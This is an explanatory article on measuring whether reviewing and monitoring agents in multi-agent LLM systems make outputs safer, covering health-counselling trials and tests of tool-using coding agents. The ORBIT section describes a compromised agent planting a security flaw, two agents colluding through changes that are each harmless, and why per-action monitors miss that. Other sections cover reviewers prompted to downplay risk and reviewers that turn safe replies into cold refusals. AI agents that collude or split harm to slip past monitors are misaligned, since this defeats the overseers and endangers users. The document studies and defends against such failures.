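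Better labels can also help developers fix a router. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) describes how a team compared a router's choices with experts' labels and listed every agent the router had missed or called unnecessarily. By working on the errors that mattered most, the team raised routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s.

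Some of these measures ignore order. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) calculates precision and recall from the set of distinct agents in each scenario, so repeated calls count once. A system that audited its first draft but sent an unaudited second draft would still have perfect recall for the auditor.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) instead compares the sequence of calls with the expected sequence. It finds the longest series of agents that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps. It then divides the length of that series by the number of calls made to get precision, and by the number expected to get recall. Suppose a turn in Cho's system should run the Empathizer, the Director and the Responsible Agent in that order, but the last two are swapped. Precision and recall are both 100% under the set-based measure and 67% under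 the sequence-based one.

### Accurate routing and safe answers

A system can call the right agents and still give unsafe answers. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) tested this in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, using a system that answers questions about health checks, such as whether a blood pressure trend is worrying and what to do about it. They put 120 questions, nearly all of which needed several agents, to the full system and to a working baseline that could call only one agent per question.

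The full system's routing had a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.989. The single-agent version's recall was 0.332, because one agent could not cover every part of a question. Language-model judges scored the full system higher overall, and two human evaluators chose its answer in about two-thirds of cases. But none of the four model judges' scores showed a significant difference in medical safety. The main judge flagged critical failures in 16 of the full system's answers (13.3%) and 18 of the single-agent version's (15.0%).

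The two versions differed more in their types of failure than in their totals. The full system invented numbers in two cases, compared with six for the single-agent version. But it misstated the direction of a trend four times and named medicines or doses twice, and the single-agent version did neither. The full system also took 1.31 times as long and cost 2.02 times as much.

Both versions ended with the same step, in which a model edited the answer under a set of safety rules. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the value of calling more content agents, not the contribution of a safety reviewer. Their result also shows why a developer cannot substitute routing scores for measuring harm.

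### Transition probabilities against chance

Agents that run often tend to have higher transition counts. The Empathizer might precede the Director more often than the Motivator does only because the controller calls the Empathizer more. Dividing each count by the number of times the first agent ran removes this effect and gives a transition probability. For the Responsible Agent, this probability is 663 out of 1,370, or about 48%.

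The program always runs the Director after the content agents, so the 48% probability that it follows the Responsible Agent reflects the design. If an average turn contained one content agent and the two supervisors, the Director would write a third of all outputs, and a random order would put it after the Responsible Agent about a third of the time. Because the order is not random, a figure above that rate does not show a strong link between the two agents.

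A better baseline keeps the fixed steps in place and shuffles only the controller's choices across turns. The developer could repeat the shuffle many times, then check whether, for example, the Planner follows the Empathizer more often in the real log than in the shuffled ones. Transitions that the program forces would be equally common in both, so they would not count as evidence of coordination.

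Transition data can be useful without establishing cause and effect. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns logs into a compact map of which steps tend to follow which, and uses it to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop runs early. In Cho's system, a similar map could flag turns that departed from the usual sequence, such as a reply sent without first being audited.

### The reply before and after the audit

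The most direct way to test the Responsible Agent is to save the Director's merged reply and compare it with what the program sends. If the two texts are identical on every turn, the audit changed nothing the user saw in those turns.

This works only if the log contains both texts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that a detailed log may still lack the evidence an analyst needs. Their criteria distinguish logs that keep the inputs and results of each operation from logs that record only identifiers, times or whether a step finished. The second kind can provide activation counts and transitions, but not how the text changed.

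A reviewer can change a text without making it safer, for example by only fixing the punctuation. The intervention rate is a more specific measure because it counts the share of reviewed outputs that the supervisor blocks or sends back for revision. Cho does not report this rate, but trials of PAIR-SAFE, another mental health system, report revision rates.

The intervention rate alone does not show how accurately a reviewer separates safe drafts from unsafe ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 draft replies are unsafe and a reviewer rejects 300. The intervention rate is 3% whether the reviewer caught all 200 and wrongly blocked 100 safe drafts, or caught only 50 and wrongly blocked 250. To distinguish these cases, people who do not know the reviewer's verdicts should label a sample of drafts, including some that the reviewer approved.

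A rate near zero is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have missed unsafe drafts or the content agents may have written none. Testers can resolve this by inserting known unsafe drafts just before the audit and counting how many reach the output. The transcripts in Cho's study may have led to few unsafe drafts, so even a full record of verdicts might have revealed little about how well the Responsible Agent detects harm.

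### Checking logs for skipped reviews

Ordinary code can search a log for reviews that were skipped or came at the wrong point. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, created a language for rules about the order of steps in a log, such as a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. In their example, a clinical triage agent skips a required check for contraindications. Its recommendation may still be right, and an evaluation of only the final answer would miss the skipped step.

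A suitable rule for Cho's system would be that the program can send a reply only after the log records an approval of its exact text. If the Director rewrote the reply after the audit and the program then sent it, this would break the rule, even though both supervisors had run. Gu and Zhu's method ties approvals to files in the same way.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures that needed between two and 50 tool calls. All seven did worst on rules about the overall order of steps. A program can use the same rules to check each call before it runs. One version blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance in five of the seven models. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations, and four models had their worst compliance under it because the agent had no chance to recover.

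A high compliance score can hide a failure to follow an important rule. In *AgentLTL*, the score is a weighted share of the rules that the agent followed, so an agent that skips a safety audit worth one-twentieth of the weight can still score 95%. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for business software from Google Cloud. Its code checks whether an agent skipped required validation steps and stops the process when a case scores below 60%. Any score of 80% or more counts as fully compliant. A developer who relies on a mandatory review should report skipped reviews separately and treat each one as a failure.

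### Replaying a turn without the auditor

Comparing a reply before and after the audit measures the auditor's effect on that turn, because in Cho's design nothing else changes the reply between the audit and the user. But the audit might also affect later turns, because the shared memory carries recent agent outputs forward. If the Responsible Agent softens one reply, the content agents may write differently afterwards. Measuring that effect requires running the conversation again without the audit.

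*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a method for this kind of experiment. Its program restores the exact state before a chosen step, changes that step, and lets the agent continue. A model can give different answers to the same input, and hosted models can do so even on settings meant to make them consistent. The program therefore repeats the process many times and compares how often each outcome occurs, with a margin of error.

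That variation means one run with the auditor and one without would prove little. A developer should also rerun the unchanged system many times to learn how much the outcome varies on its own. Shah bases the method on such reruns, and warns that rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so an early step can seem important when a later one caused the failure.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that when no later step reads an agent's output, replacing its message with an empty one leaves the distribution of what later agents receive unchanged. So if the Responsible Agent's comments went only into the log, removing it would not change any reply, and its 1,370 activations would have produced only a record.

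Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to replay because every rerun needs more model calls and may change the context that later agents see. Their alternative uses a single run. A language model traces which statements in the final answer came from which earlier ones, and an algorithm divides the credit among the agents. On a medical question-answering task with three agents, the method needed 85.7% fewer calls than testing every combination of agents, and ranked the agents similarly.

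The method that needs less computation works better for agents that supply content than for a gatekeeper. An auditor that approves 99 replies and stops one dangerous one contributes almost no text, yet it may have prevented the worst outcome in the log. Jiang and colleagues found cases where an agent's contribution to the content did not match the damage from its failure. Replay can detect the auditor's effect if the test includes enough dangerous replies.

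### Estimating how many unsafe replies remain

The conditions for a supervisor to constrain other agents can be written as a formula for the share of replies that are still unsafe after review:

> residual unsafe share = u(1 − c·s·d·b·f)

Here *u* is the share of replies that are unsafe before review. Each of the other factors applies only to the unsafe replies that passed the previous stage:

| Factor | Share of the remaining unsafe replies for which... | Evidence for it |
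|---|---|---|
| c | the controller calls the reviewer | Activation log |
| s | the reviewer sees the text and context it needs | Saved reviewer inputs |
| d | the reviewer recognises the problem | Labelled or deliberately unsafe drafts |
| b | the system acts on the verdict | What the program did after each rejection |
| f | the user gets something safe instead | Labels on the final replies |

Suppose that 2% of replies are unsafe, the controller always calls the reviewer, and the reviewer always sees what it needs. It recognises half of the unsafe replies, the system acts on 90% of those verdicts, and 80% of the resulting replacements are safe. Then:

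> 2% × (1 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 2% × 0.64 = 1.28%

In an illustrative case, not drawn from Cho's system, 200 of 10,000 replies are unsafe before review. The reviewer recognises 100 of them, the system acts on 90, and 72 end up safe, which leaves 128 unsafe. For Cho's system, the activation count supplies *c*, but the paper gives no value for any other factor.

In this example, the reviewer already runs every time, so the activation rate cannot reduce the remaining share any further. Raising detection from 50% to 90% would cut that share to about 0.70%. If the system ignored every rejection, the share would stay at 2%.

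The factors need not be independent, because each is a share of the replies left by the previous stage. But the developer must measure each factor on those replies only. If a reviewer rejects 2% of drafts, and the system obeys every approval and ignores every rejection, the system follows 98% of the reviewer's verdicts, yet *b* is zero. Averages can also hide differences between kinds of harm, since a reviewer may catch every insult and miss most bad advice about medication.

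The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer does by revising replies that were already safe. The reviewer might, for example, remove a crisis number or replace a warm reply with a cold refusal. Including this harm adds the term (1 − u)·r·h, where *r* is the share of safe replies that the reviewer changes and *h* is the share of those changes that make the reply unsafe. If the reviewer rewrites a tenth of the 9,800 safe replies and 2% of the rewrites are harmful, the total rises from 128 to about 148. If it rewrites half of them, the total is 226, more than the 200 unsafe replies the system would have sent without a reviewer.

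## Trials of reviewing agents in health conversations

Cho did not report a run without the auditor, but other researchers have run health conversations with and without a reviewing agent. One trial also compared two reviewers with different instructions, and the instructions made a large difference.

### PAIR-SAFE and its two judges

PAIR-SAFE is a counselling system with two agents. The Responder writes a reply, and the Judge reads it before the user does. The Judge can allow the reply or send it back with feedback for one revision, but cannot block it. In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe 259 simulated conversations in each of three conditions: no Judge, a generic Judge, and a Judge with a clinical rubric.

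The generic Judge was prompted to check whether the reply was appropriate, empathetic and helpful, and whether it avoided harmful language and unsafe advice. Under the prompt, minor stylistic flaws alone were not grounds for revision.

The rubric came from the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which clinicians use to score counselling sessions. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit, such as drinking, instead of telling them to change. The rubric Judge looked at the four most recent turns. It rated four qualities, including empathy and partnership, from 1 to 5. It also counted ten behaviours, including questions, attempts to persuade, and reflections, which restate what the person has said. A reply passed only if it reached the threshold on every measure. Each threshold was halfway between the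 average for good human counselling sessions and the average for poor ones. When a reply fell short, the Responder received feedback on the measure it had failed, with worked examples.

A language model played the person seeking help, using the emotions, beliefs and symptoms in a real counselling transcript. The model and the Responder both started with the first third of that transcript.

The generic Judge sent back 0.39% of replies, and the rubric Judge sent back 32.67%. Cho's log contains 1,370 activations. If each Judge were activated that many times, the generic Judge would send back about five replies and the rubric Judge about 448.

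The conversations differed accordingly:

| Measure | No Judge | Generic Judge | Rubric Judge | Effect of the rubric Judge (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended behaviours per turn | 0.456 | 0.467 | 1.099 | 1.81 |
| Partnership (1–5) | 4.545 | 4.636 | 4.968 | 1.08 |
| Reflections per question | 1.188 | 1.398 | 5.620 | 0.98 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 4.630 | 4.714 | 4.903 | 0.65 |
| Encouraging talk of change (1–5) | 3.994 | 4.091 | 4.097 | 0.23 |
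| Questions per turn | 0.470 | 0.464 | 0.235 | −1.39 |
| Persuading or confronting, per turn | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The last column compares the rubric Judge with no Judge using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A *d* of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

The generic Judge's conversations differed significantly from those with no Judge on two of the paper's 20 measures. The generic Judge sends back only about one reply in 256, so these differences probably arose by chance. The larger had a *d* of 0.35, so the rubric Judge's small effects may also be due to chance. For example, its effect on encouraging talk of change almost disappears when compared with the generic Judge (*d* = 0.01).

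The paper's main table lists GPT-6-Sol as the Responder, but the methods section lists the much older GPT-4o-mini. The averages and test statistics in that table also fit 154 conversations per condition, not 259. These inconsistencies do not undermine the main pattern, because recommended behaviours, partnership and reflections per question also rose with all four other Responder models that Kim and colleagues tried.

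### What made the rubric Judge stricter

Kim and colleagues conclude that generic judges rely on surface impressions and miss clinically meaningful problems. That may be right, but their two judges differed in more than their criteria. The generic Judge made one overall decision and was told to tolerate small flaws. The rubric Judge triggered a revision if any score missed its threshold, and its feedback included examples of how to fix the problem. The trial did not include a generic Judge with a stricter prompt, which might have intervened far more often.

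The thresholds may also have been a poor fit for single replies. On the same Judge's scale, good human sessions averaged 3.69 for partnership and 0.88 reflections per question. The Responder averaged higher on both without a Judge, yet about a third of its replies failed when the rubric Judge reviewed them. A likely reason is that the thresholds came from whole sessions, which averaged 42 turns, while the Judge applied them to four turns at a time. A good short exchange may contain no praise or reflection.

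Kim and colleagues tested the Judge mainly on whole sessions, where it clearly separated good counselling from poor. On most measures, its scores tracked those of a clinician who coded 50 sessions. They also tested it on single replies from CounselBench, a set of counselling answers with quality labels. Its four overall ratings still separated good replies from poor ones, but its ratio of reflections to questions and its count of persuading and confronting did not. Some of the 448 interventions in the example above could therefore rest on measures that are weak indicators of a single reply's quality.

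### Whether the revisions improved the replies

The rubric Judge also scored the finished conversations, which favours the condition in which the Responder revised its replies to satisfy that Judge. The feedback included instructions to replace at least one question when a reply relied too heavily on them, and to use words such as "we" and "together" when partnership was low. More partnership and fewer questions therefore show that the Responder followed the feedback, but they do not establish that the counselling got better. The MITI sets no ideal number for each behaviour, and a counsellor who offers more than five reflections per question may not be better than one who offers a single reflection per question.

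Human ratings provide stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues recruited 60 mental health professionals, who gave 206 ratings to original replies and 214 to revised ones. For each rating, they saw a conversation history with one reply and did not know whether it was original or revised. Revised replies scored higher on average for safety (4.43 versus 4.03, *d* = 0.71), empathy (4.37 versus 4.09) and actionability, or how usable the reply was (3.43 versus 2.92). Readability, connection and factual consistency also improved. The score for giving medical advice was low before revision and did not change significantly.

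These ratings compare replies before and after revision, so they cover only the replies that the Judge sent back. If the sample was typical, the 0.40 gain in safety on a third of replies averages about 0.13 across all replies.

A clinician on the research team also compared 48 pairs of original and revised replies and judged 30 revisions better, 8 about the same and 10 worse. The comparison was not blind, since the scale asked how the revised reply compared with the original. One of the revisions judged worse was a reply to a person who wanted to track their blood glucose. The original reply praised this and asked what changes they were considering. The revision kept the praise but replaced the question with an offer to explore options together. According to the clinician's notes, it scored 2 out of 5 because the original had invited the person to talk about changing and the revision had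 not.

If the clinician's proportions held for the 448 interventions in the example, about 280 replies would be better, 75 would be essentially unchanged and 93 would be worse. "Worse" here means weaker counselling, and none of the published examples is dangerous. Still, a reviewer can worsen one in five of the replies it revises without its intervention rate showing this. The generic Judge intervened five times, so it could have made at most five replies worse.

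The loss of questions matters because motivational interviewing aims to get people to voice their own reasons for change. The system improved most of what the rubric measured, but with three of the five Responder models, the score for encouraging such talk was significantly lower with the rubric Judge than with no Judge.

### Further rounds of revision

Kim and colleagues also let the Responder revise up to four times. They judged whole conversations against a looser threshold, set two standard deviations below the average for good human sessions. Without revision, 69.0% of conversations passed. The share rose to 77.3% after one round, 83.9% after two, 86.7% after three and 87.8% after four.

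They recommend a single round, arguing that it captures most of the benefit. The pass rates support this only partly, since the first round produced 8.2 of the 18.8 points gained and the second added another 6.7. Their reading of the replies supports the recommendation better, because the first revision usually fixed a clear fault, such as too many questions or a pushy tone, whereas later revisions became more generic.

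Even after four rounds, about 12% of conversations fell short, and a Judge that cannot block has no further remedy.

### Few harmful replies to catch

PAIR-SAFE's trial provides little evidence about dangerous replies because its conversations contained so few of them. The Responder persuaded or confronted the person about once in 200 turns (0.005 per turn) with no Judge, and at about the same rate (0.006) with the rubric Judge. The rate without a Judge was already so low that it could hardly fall. Persuasion is also a milder fault than, for example, encouraging self-harm.

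The rubric was not designed to find more serious faults either. The prompt instructs the Judge to assess only how well a reply follows motivational interviewing, not whether its content is medically or therapeutically accurate. A warm, collaborative reply with a wrong dose could therefore score well. Kim and colleagues say that the system is not for crises or self-harm, and that good MITI scores do not imply that it handles them safely. A developer would have to write separate criteria for reviewing such cases.

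### EmoGuard and advice every three turns

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) started with chatbots that did cause problems, at least for simulated users. They tested characters on Character.AI, a site where people chat with fictional personalities. GPT-4o played users with depression, delusions or psychosis, and filled in a psychological questionnaire before and after each conversation. For depression this was the PHQ-9, which has nine items and is scored from 0 to 27. Clinicians treat a rise of five points as a meaningful deterioration.

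EmoGuard is the reviewer in this system. After every three turns, one agent looks for signs of distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A manager agent combines their findings into advice for the chatbot. EmoGuard cannot block or rewrite a reply, and its advice can affect only later replies. A cruel reply on the first turn would therefore reach the user two turns before the first review.

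Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard with two characters, a domineering chief executive named Alex Volkov in a fast-paced style called Roar and a Possessive Demon in a quick-witted style called Meow. With EmoGuard, no simulated user's PHQ-9 score rose by five points or more in either setting, but 8.3% of those who talked to Alex still had a rise of more than three points. After Qiu and colleagues updated EmoGuard's instructions using the conversations that had gone worst, that figure fell to zero.

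It is hard to judge the size of the improvement because the paper gives two sets of starting figures:

| Setting | Deterioration without EmoGuard, in the set-up | Deterioration without EmoGuard, in the results | With EmoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Volkov, Roar | 29.2% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Possessive Demon, Meow | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0% |

The original evaluation used three simulated patients for each disorder. Each patient had eight conversations with each character, so each character had 24 conversations per disorder. The figures of 29.2%, 8.3% and 4.2% correspond to seven, two and one of these 24. No whole number of conversations out of 24 gives 9.4%, so that figure must come from a different sample or contain an error.

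If the EmoGuard tests also used 24 conversations each, a fall to zero would be unlikely to happen by chance from a starting figure of seven, but could easily happen by chance from one or two. Zero out of 24 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 12%. Even that calculation assumes the conversations are independent, although they come from only three patients.

If the improvement with Alex is real, the advice worked even though it conflicted with the content agent's role, which is to be domineering. In the example Qiu and colleagues give, the character keeps his manner but drops the dismissive language. EmoGuard's manager agent helps by fitting its advice to the character's traits.

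However, the trial does not show that EmoGuard's monitoring was responsible. The chatbot also received extra text about treating the user well, and a fixed reminder every three turns might have had the same effect. Testing a version with such a reminder and no monitoring agents would separate the two explanations.

### Screening before the reply and a gate after it

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that uses a numerical rule to review answers to patients' medical questions. Two evaluator agents score each answer, one for clinical risk and the other for the risk that it contains invented or unsupported claims. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise refines or blocks it. The whole process takes about 13.8 seconds per question on average.

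Before the gate, a controller sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs that the patient is vulnerable, such as pregnancy or old age. If it lacks important information, it asks the patient multiple-choice questions. Ordinary rules then turn the category and the patient's circumstances into instructions for the agent that writes the answer, such as "do not prescribe".

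Nasarian and colleagues illustrate the system with a woman six months pregnant who asks whether she can take aspirin. The controller notes the pregnancy, the writing agent tells her to consult her obstetrician or midwife, and both evaluators approve. The gate changed nothing in this case, because the controller's instructions had already shaped the answer. The system scored better than GPT-4o-mini alone on three benchmarks, but that comparison tests the screening, instructions and gate together, so it does not isolate the gate's effect.

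The same example raises the question of whether the system blocks acceptable answers. Without the system, GPT-4o-mini also told the woman to consult her doctor, but added that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and advise against regular or high doses. Nasarian and colleagues class this answer as high-risk because it amounts to prescribing without knowing the patient. Yet the guidelines they cite recommend aspirin for some pregnant women at high risk, and a reader could reasonably find this answer more useful than the approved one.

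### Three tiers of reviewers

One system of medical safety agents copies the hospital hierarchy in which a nurse may pass a difficult case to a physician, who may pass it to a specialist. A model decides what expertise a case needs and assigns agents to three tiers, with up to three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its reasons and confidence, and recommends whether to escalate the case.

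A case becomes a candidate for escalation if any agent in the tier, or the tier as a group, recommends it. The next tier can decline the case. The second tier accepted 85.0% of escalations from the first, and the third accepted 70.1% of those from the second. At the end, another agent reads all the opinions and makes the decision, so a warning from one reviewer is only advisory.

The developers compared the system with a plain model, with one model playing all three tiers in a single prompt, and with other multi-agent systems. One of these was AutoDefense, which uses several agents to filter harmful responses. These are the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, with the spread after each average. Higher is better in the first four rows:

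| Benchmark | Plain model | One model playing all tiers | AutoDefense | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical prompts (red teaming) | 44.9 ± 5.9 | 48.7 ± 4.2 | 49.5 ± 0.7 | 58.3 ± 2.8 |
| Health questions from SafetyBench | 90.5 ± 1.2 | 83.6 ± 0.3 | 87.0 ± 2.0 | 93.4 ± 2.1 |
| Medical triage | 44.2 ± 9.5 | 53.8 ± 3.1 | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 57.9 ± 2.5 |
| Health prompts with adversarial images | 62.0 ± 4.8 | 79.0 ± 2.4 | 71.8 ± 1.7 | 80.0 ± 3.1 |
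| MedSafetyBench (1–5) | 4.74 ± 0.10 | 4.86 ± 0.01 | 4.72 ± 0.05 | 4.88 ± 0.02 |

The tiered system's clearest advantage was on the difficult medical prompts, where it beat the best alternative by 8.2 points, followed by triage, where it led by 3.4 points. Its leads on SafetyBench (1.3 points) and on prompts with images (0.5 points) were smaller than the spread in its own scores. These benchmarks consist of separate questions or requests, so the results do not show how the system would handle a conversation that becomes riskier over many turns.

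Separate agents did better than one model playing every role, by anywhere from one point on the prompts with images to almost ten on SafetyBench. On SafetyBench, the role-playing model did much worse than the plain model, and AutoDefense also scored below the plain model. With OpenAI's o3, AutoDefense scored 46.5 on triage, compared with 55.4 for o3 alone. SafetyBench and the triage test use multiple-choice questions, which a filter for harmful text was not built to answer. Even so, a developer cannot assume that adding reviewers won't make a system worse.

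### An unclear scale and the removal of each tier

MedSafetyBench consists of unethical or dangerous medical requests that a model should refuse, and the developers probably reversed its scale so that 5 is safest. They describe the score as a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 on which lower is safer, but they treat increases as improvements, including a rise from 4.81 to 4.93 when the agents could discuss cases within and between tiers. If lower were safer, the tiered system's 4.88 would be terrible, and the plain model would have complied with almost everything.

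Whether higher or lower scores are safer affects how to read more than one row of the table, because the developers also used this benchmark to test what each tier contributes. They removed the agents in one tier at a time. The score fell most without the first tier, less without the second, and least without the third. If higher scores are safer, the first tier contributed the most to safety, but if lower scores are safer, removing it would have helped the most.

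Assuming that higher is safer, the developers credit the first tier's position as the initial filter, but its size could also explain the result. Removing the first tier took away three agents, while removing the third took away one, which also handled fewer cases. Removing one agent from each tier in turn, on cases that reach all three tiers, would be a fairer comparison.

A separate experiment gives better support for strong early review. The developers kept the tiers but changed which models filled them. Putting the most capable models in the first tier and weaker ones above them worked almost as well as using the most capable model everywhere. The opposite order was less safe. This fits the escalation rule, since a dangerous case that the first tier rates as low-risk may never reach a better model.

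The developers also added faulty agents, prompted to rate risks as low, justify doing little and avoid escalation. Safety scores fell as the share of faulty agents grew, but they stayed higher than those of two other medical multi-agent systems in the same test. The tiers therefore gave only partial protection against bad reviewers, because faulty agents in the next tier can still reject an honest agent's call for escalation.

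### Several small agents or one larger model

A larger model can do more than a team of smaller ones. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) tested this with a system that writes practice counselling sessions for training other models. Five agents each draft a reply using one technique, such as asking a question or offering a solution. A planning agent sets the session's goals, a technique agent chooses techniques for the current turn, and a final agent merges the drafts. The planning and technique agents are supervisors that coordinate other agents, but the system has no reviewer.

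GPT-4o scored sessions with and without these supervisors on a scale from 0 to 6 that psychologists use to assess therapists' skills. Without the technique agent, the score for interpersonal effectiveness fell from 4.30 to 3.86 and the score for collaboration from 3.43 to 3.09. Without the planning agent, collaboration fell to 3.29, but the score for the bond between counsellor and client, measured on a separate scale, rose very slightly. Mandal and colleagues suggest that the plan may make the counsellor rigid.

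The full system, built mostly from 8-billion-parameter agents, outperformed a single model of that size prompted to do all the same tasks, but a single 70-billion-parameter model outperformed the full system. For a developer with a fixed budget, the relevant alternative to adding a reviewer may therefore be using a better content agent. PAIR-SAFE's gains with GPT-6-Sol show that a reviewer can still change a strong model's replies, although, as with all of PAIR-SAFE's conversation scores, the Judge was scoring replies it had influenced.

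### What simulated users leave out

All of these trials used simulated users instead of people in need of help. This is a sensible precaution, and it lets researchers start the same conversation several times with different reviewers. But a simulated user's reactions are another model's output, limited by the researchers' instructions.

PAIR-SAFE's simulated user gave replies that were closer in meaning to those of the person in the original transcript than to a stranger's (0.71 compared with 0.45, where 1 means identical). But the transcripts record how people responded to a human counsellor, so they provide no evidence of how the same people would respond to a revised reply from a machine, or whether they would notice that the machine had stopped asking them questions.

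EmoGuard's results depend even more on the simulated user, because they come from the simulated user's own questionnaire answers. The PHQ-9 asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, but the simulated users retook it right after ten turns of chat, so a five-point rise does not mean what it would for a patient. In the original evaluation, scores on a delusion questionnaire rose in over 90% of conversations. The characters may have been that harmful, or GPT-4o may tend to give higher-scoring answers when it repeats a questionnaire. Conversations with a harmless chatbot would have helped distinguish these explanations.

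A worse mood at the end of a session does not always mean the counselling was bad, either. For clients with a negative attitude, GPT-4o's scores for the client's emotions favoured a simpler system over MAGneT. But psychologists who compared the sessions preferred MAGneT's in at least 76% of comparisons on each of nine aspects, including safety. Mandal and colleagues think that their counsellor challenged these clients, who expressed more negative feelings as a result, and that GPT-4o gave it lower scores for this. A reviewer that optimised a simulated user's mood might learn to avoid such challenges.

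Simulated users can also be too consistent to test a safety reviewer. PAIR-SAFE instructs its simulated user not to invent any symptom, belief or life event that does not fit the themes of the original transcript. A real person who came to talk about drinking might mention on the twentieth turn that they had stopped taking their medication, or that they did not want to be alive. Neither Judge would have had to review a reply to such a message unless the transcript already contained signs of these problems.

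## Tests of reviewers and coded checks in systems that use tools

PAIR-SAFE's Judge had few harmful replies to catch. Researchers testing agents that use tools avoid this problem by introducing the harm themselves, for example by instructing one agent to damage work it shares with others. They can also check the outcome more directly, because a harmful action leaves a changed file or database record.

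### A separate reviewer for generated code

In an early comparison, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, gave 100 coding tasks to a system in which one agent wrote the code and another, called Safeguard, checked it, and to a version in which a single agent did both jobs. The separate reviewer improved the detection of unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model.

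The reviewer was no more capable than the agent it reviewed, so the gain came from dividing the work. GPT-3.5-turbo may have benefited more because it was worse at handling two sets of instructions in one prompt. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the benefit may have shrunk since 2023. In the tiered medical system, which used a somewhat newer model, separate agents still did better than one model playing every role.

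The test measured only whether Safeguard recognised dangerous code. In AutoGen, what happens next depends on how the developer programs the conversation between agents.

### One compromised agent and two colluding agents

Most studies of defences test one mechanism against one kind of attack. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for running several defences against several attacks on the same tasks. In the main experiment, a team of agents works on one software project, each fixing a different reported problem in a shared copy of the code. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that is now a generation old.

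In one attack, the researchers instructed a single agent to fix its assigned problem properly and also add a security flaw. In the other, two agents colluded by making changes that were each harmless alone but together created a security flaw.

The researchers tried four defences:

- A safety prompt warned the agents to look out for suspicious code.
- A monitor read each message and tool call in isolation and scored it from 0 to 1 for suspicion. The program blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more and told the agent so.
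- A guardian agent worked in the same way, but also read everything that the agent under review had produced so far.
- An isolation design gave the agents summaries of tool results, written by a second model that had no tools, instead of the results themselves.

The monitor and the guardian are gatekeepers with binding verdicts, but those verdicts come from GPT-5 Nano, which is much smaller than the model it reviews.

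The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the attack succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) |
| Safety prompt | 64% (50–76) | 40% (28–54) |
| Monitor | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) |
| Guardian | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) |
| Isolation | 48% (35–62) | 24% (14–37) |

The researchers tested every defence on the same 50 sets of problems, so they could also compare matching runs. In those comparisons, the monitor cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points (interval 46 to 74). Its effect on collusion was zero (interval −14 to +14 points).

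That interval is consistent with a modest benefit. But it rules out that the monitor worked equally well against both attacks and only looked worse on collusion because collusion succeeded less often to begin with. The monitor prevented five-sixths of the successful attacks by a single agent. If it had prevented the same proportion of successful collusion, the 30% success rate would have fallen by 25 points, which is well outside the interval.

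An LLM judge decided which attacks had succeeded. It agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 sampled cases, and errors at that rate could not produce a 60-point difference.

### Why single actions can hide a combined harm

In a hospital system, one agent might order drug A for a patient while another orders drug B. Each drug is a normal treatment, but together they are dangerous. A reviewer that reads only the order for drug A must give it the same score whether or not drug B has also been ordered. Approving the order can let the dangerous combination through, but rejecting it means also rejecting drug A for every patient who needs it. This is an example of Ferrando's result that no monitor can distinguish two situations that look identical to it.

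Lowering the blocking threshold does not solve the problem, because the order for drug A is no more suspicious than thousands of ordinary orders. The monitor's behavior in ORBIT fits this explanation. It stepped in repeatedly when one agent was compromised but found almost nothing to block when two agents colluded.

The guardian's memory kept a separate history for each agent, so it never read the two halves of the flaw together. In the hospital example, it would have a record of every drug the first agent had ordered but none of the second agent's orders. Hagag and colleagues did not test a reviewer that read both agents' work, or one that inspected the finished code. Either would have the information it needed, although it would still have to recognise the flaw.

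The reviewers' instructions may also have contributed, because the published criteria for the monitor and the guardian list signs of planted instructions and compromised agents but not of collusion. Better criteria might help reviewers detect colluding agents that leave clues in their messages, but they could not help a reviewer that reads changes one at a time when each is harmless by itself.

### False blocks and second attempts

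The researchers also ran the coding tasks with no attack. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of these 50 runs, or 28%. Even so, the agents fixed 52.0% of the problems when monitored and 55.5% when not, a difference that could be due to chance. A blocked agent usually found another way to do the same work.

Raising the threshold reduced the false blocks but let more attacks through:

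| Threshold | Attack success, monitor | False blocks, monitor | Attack success, guardian | False blocks, guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

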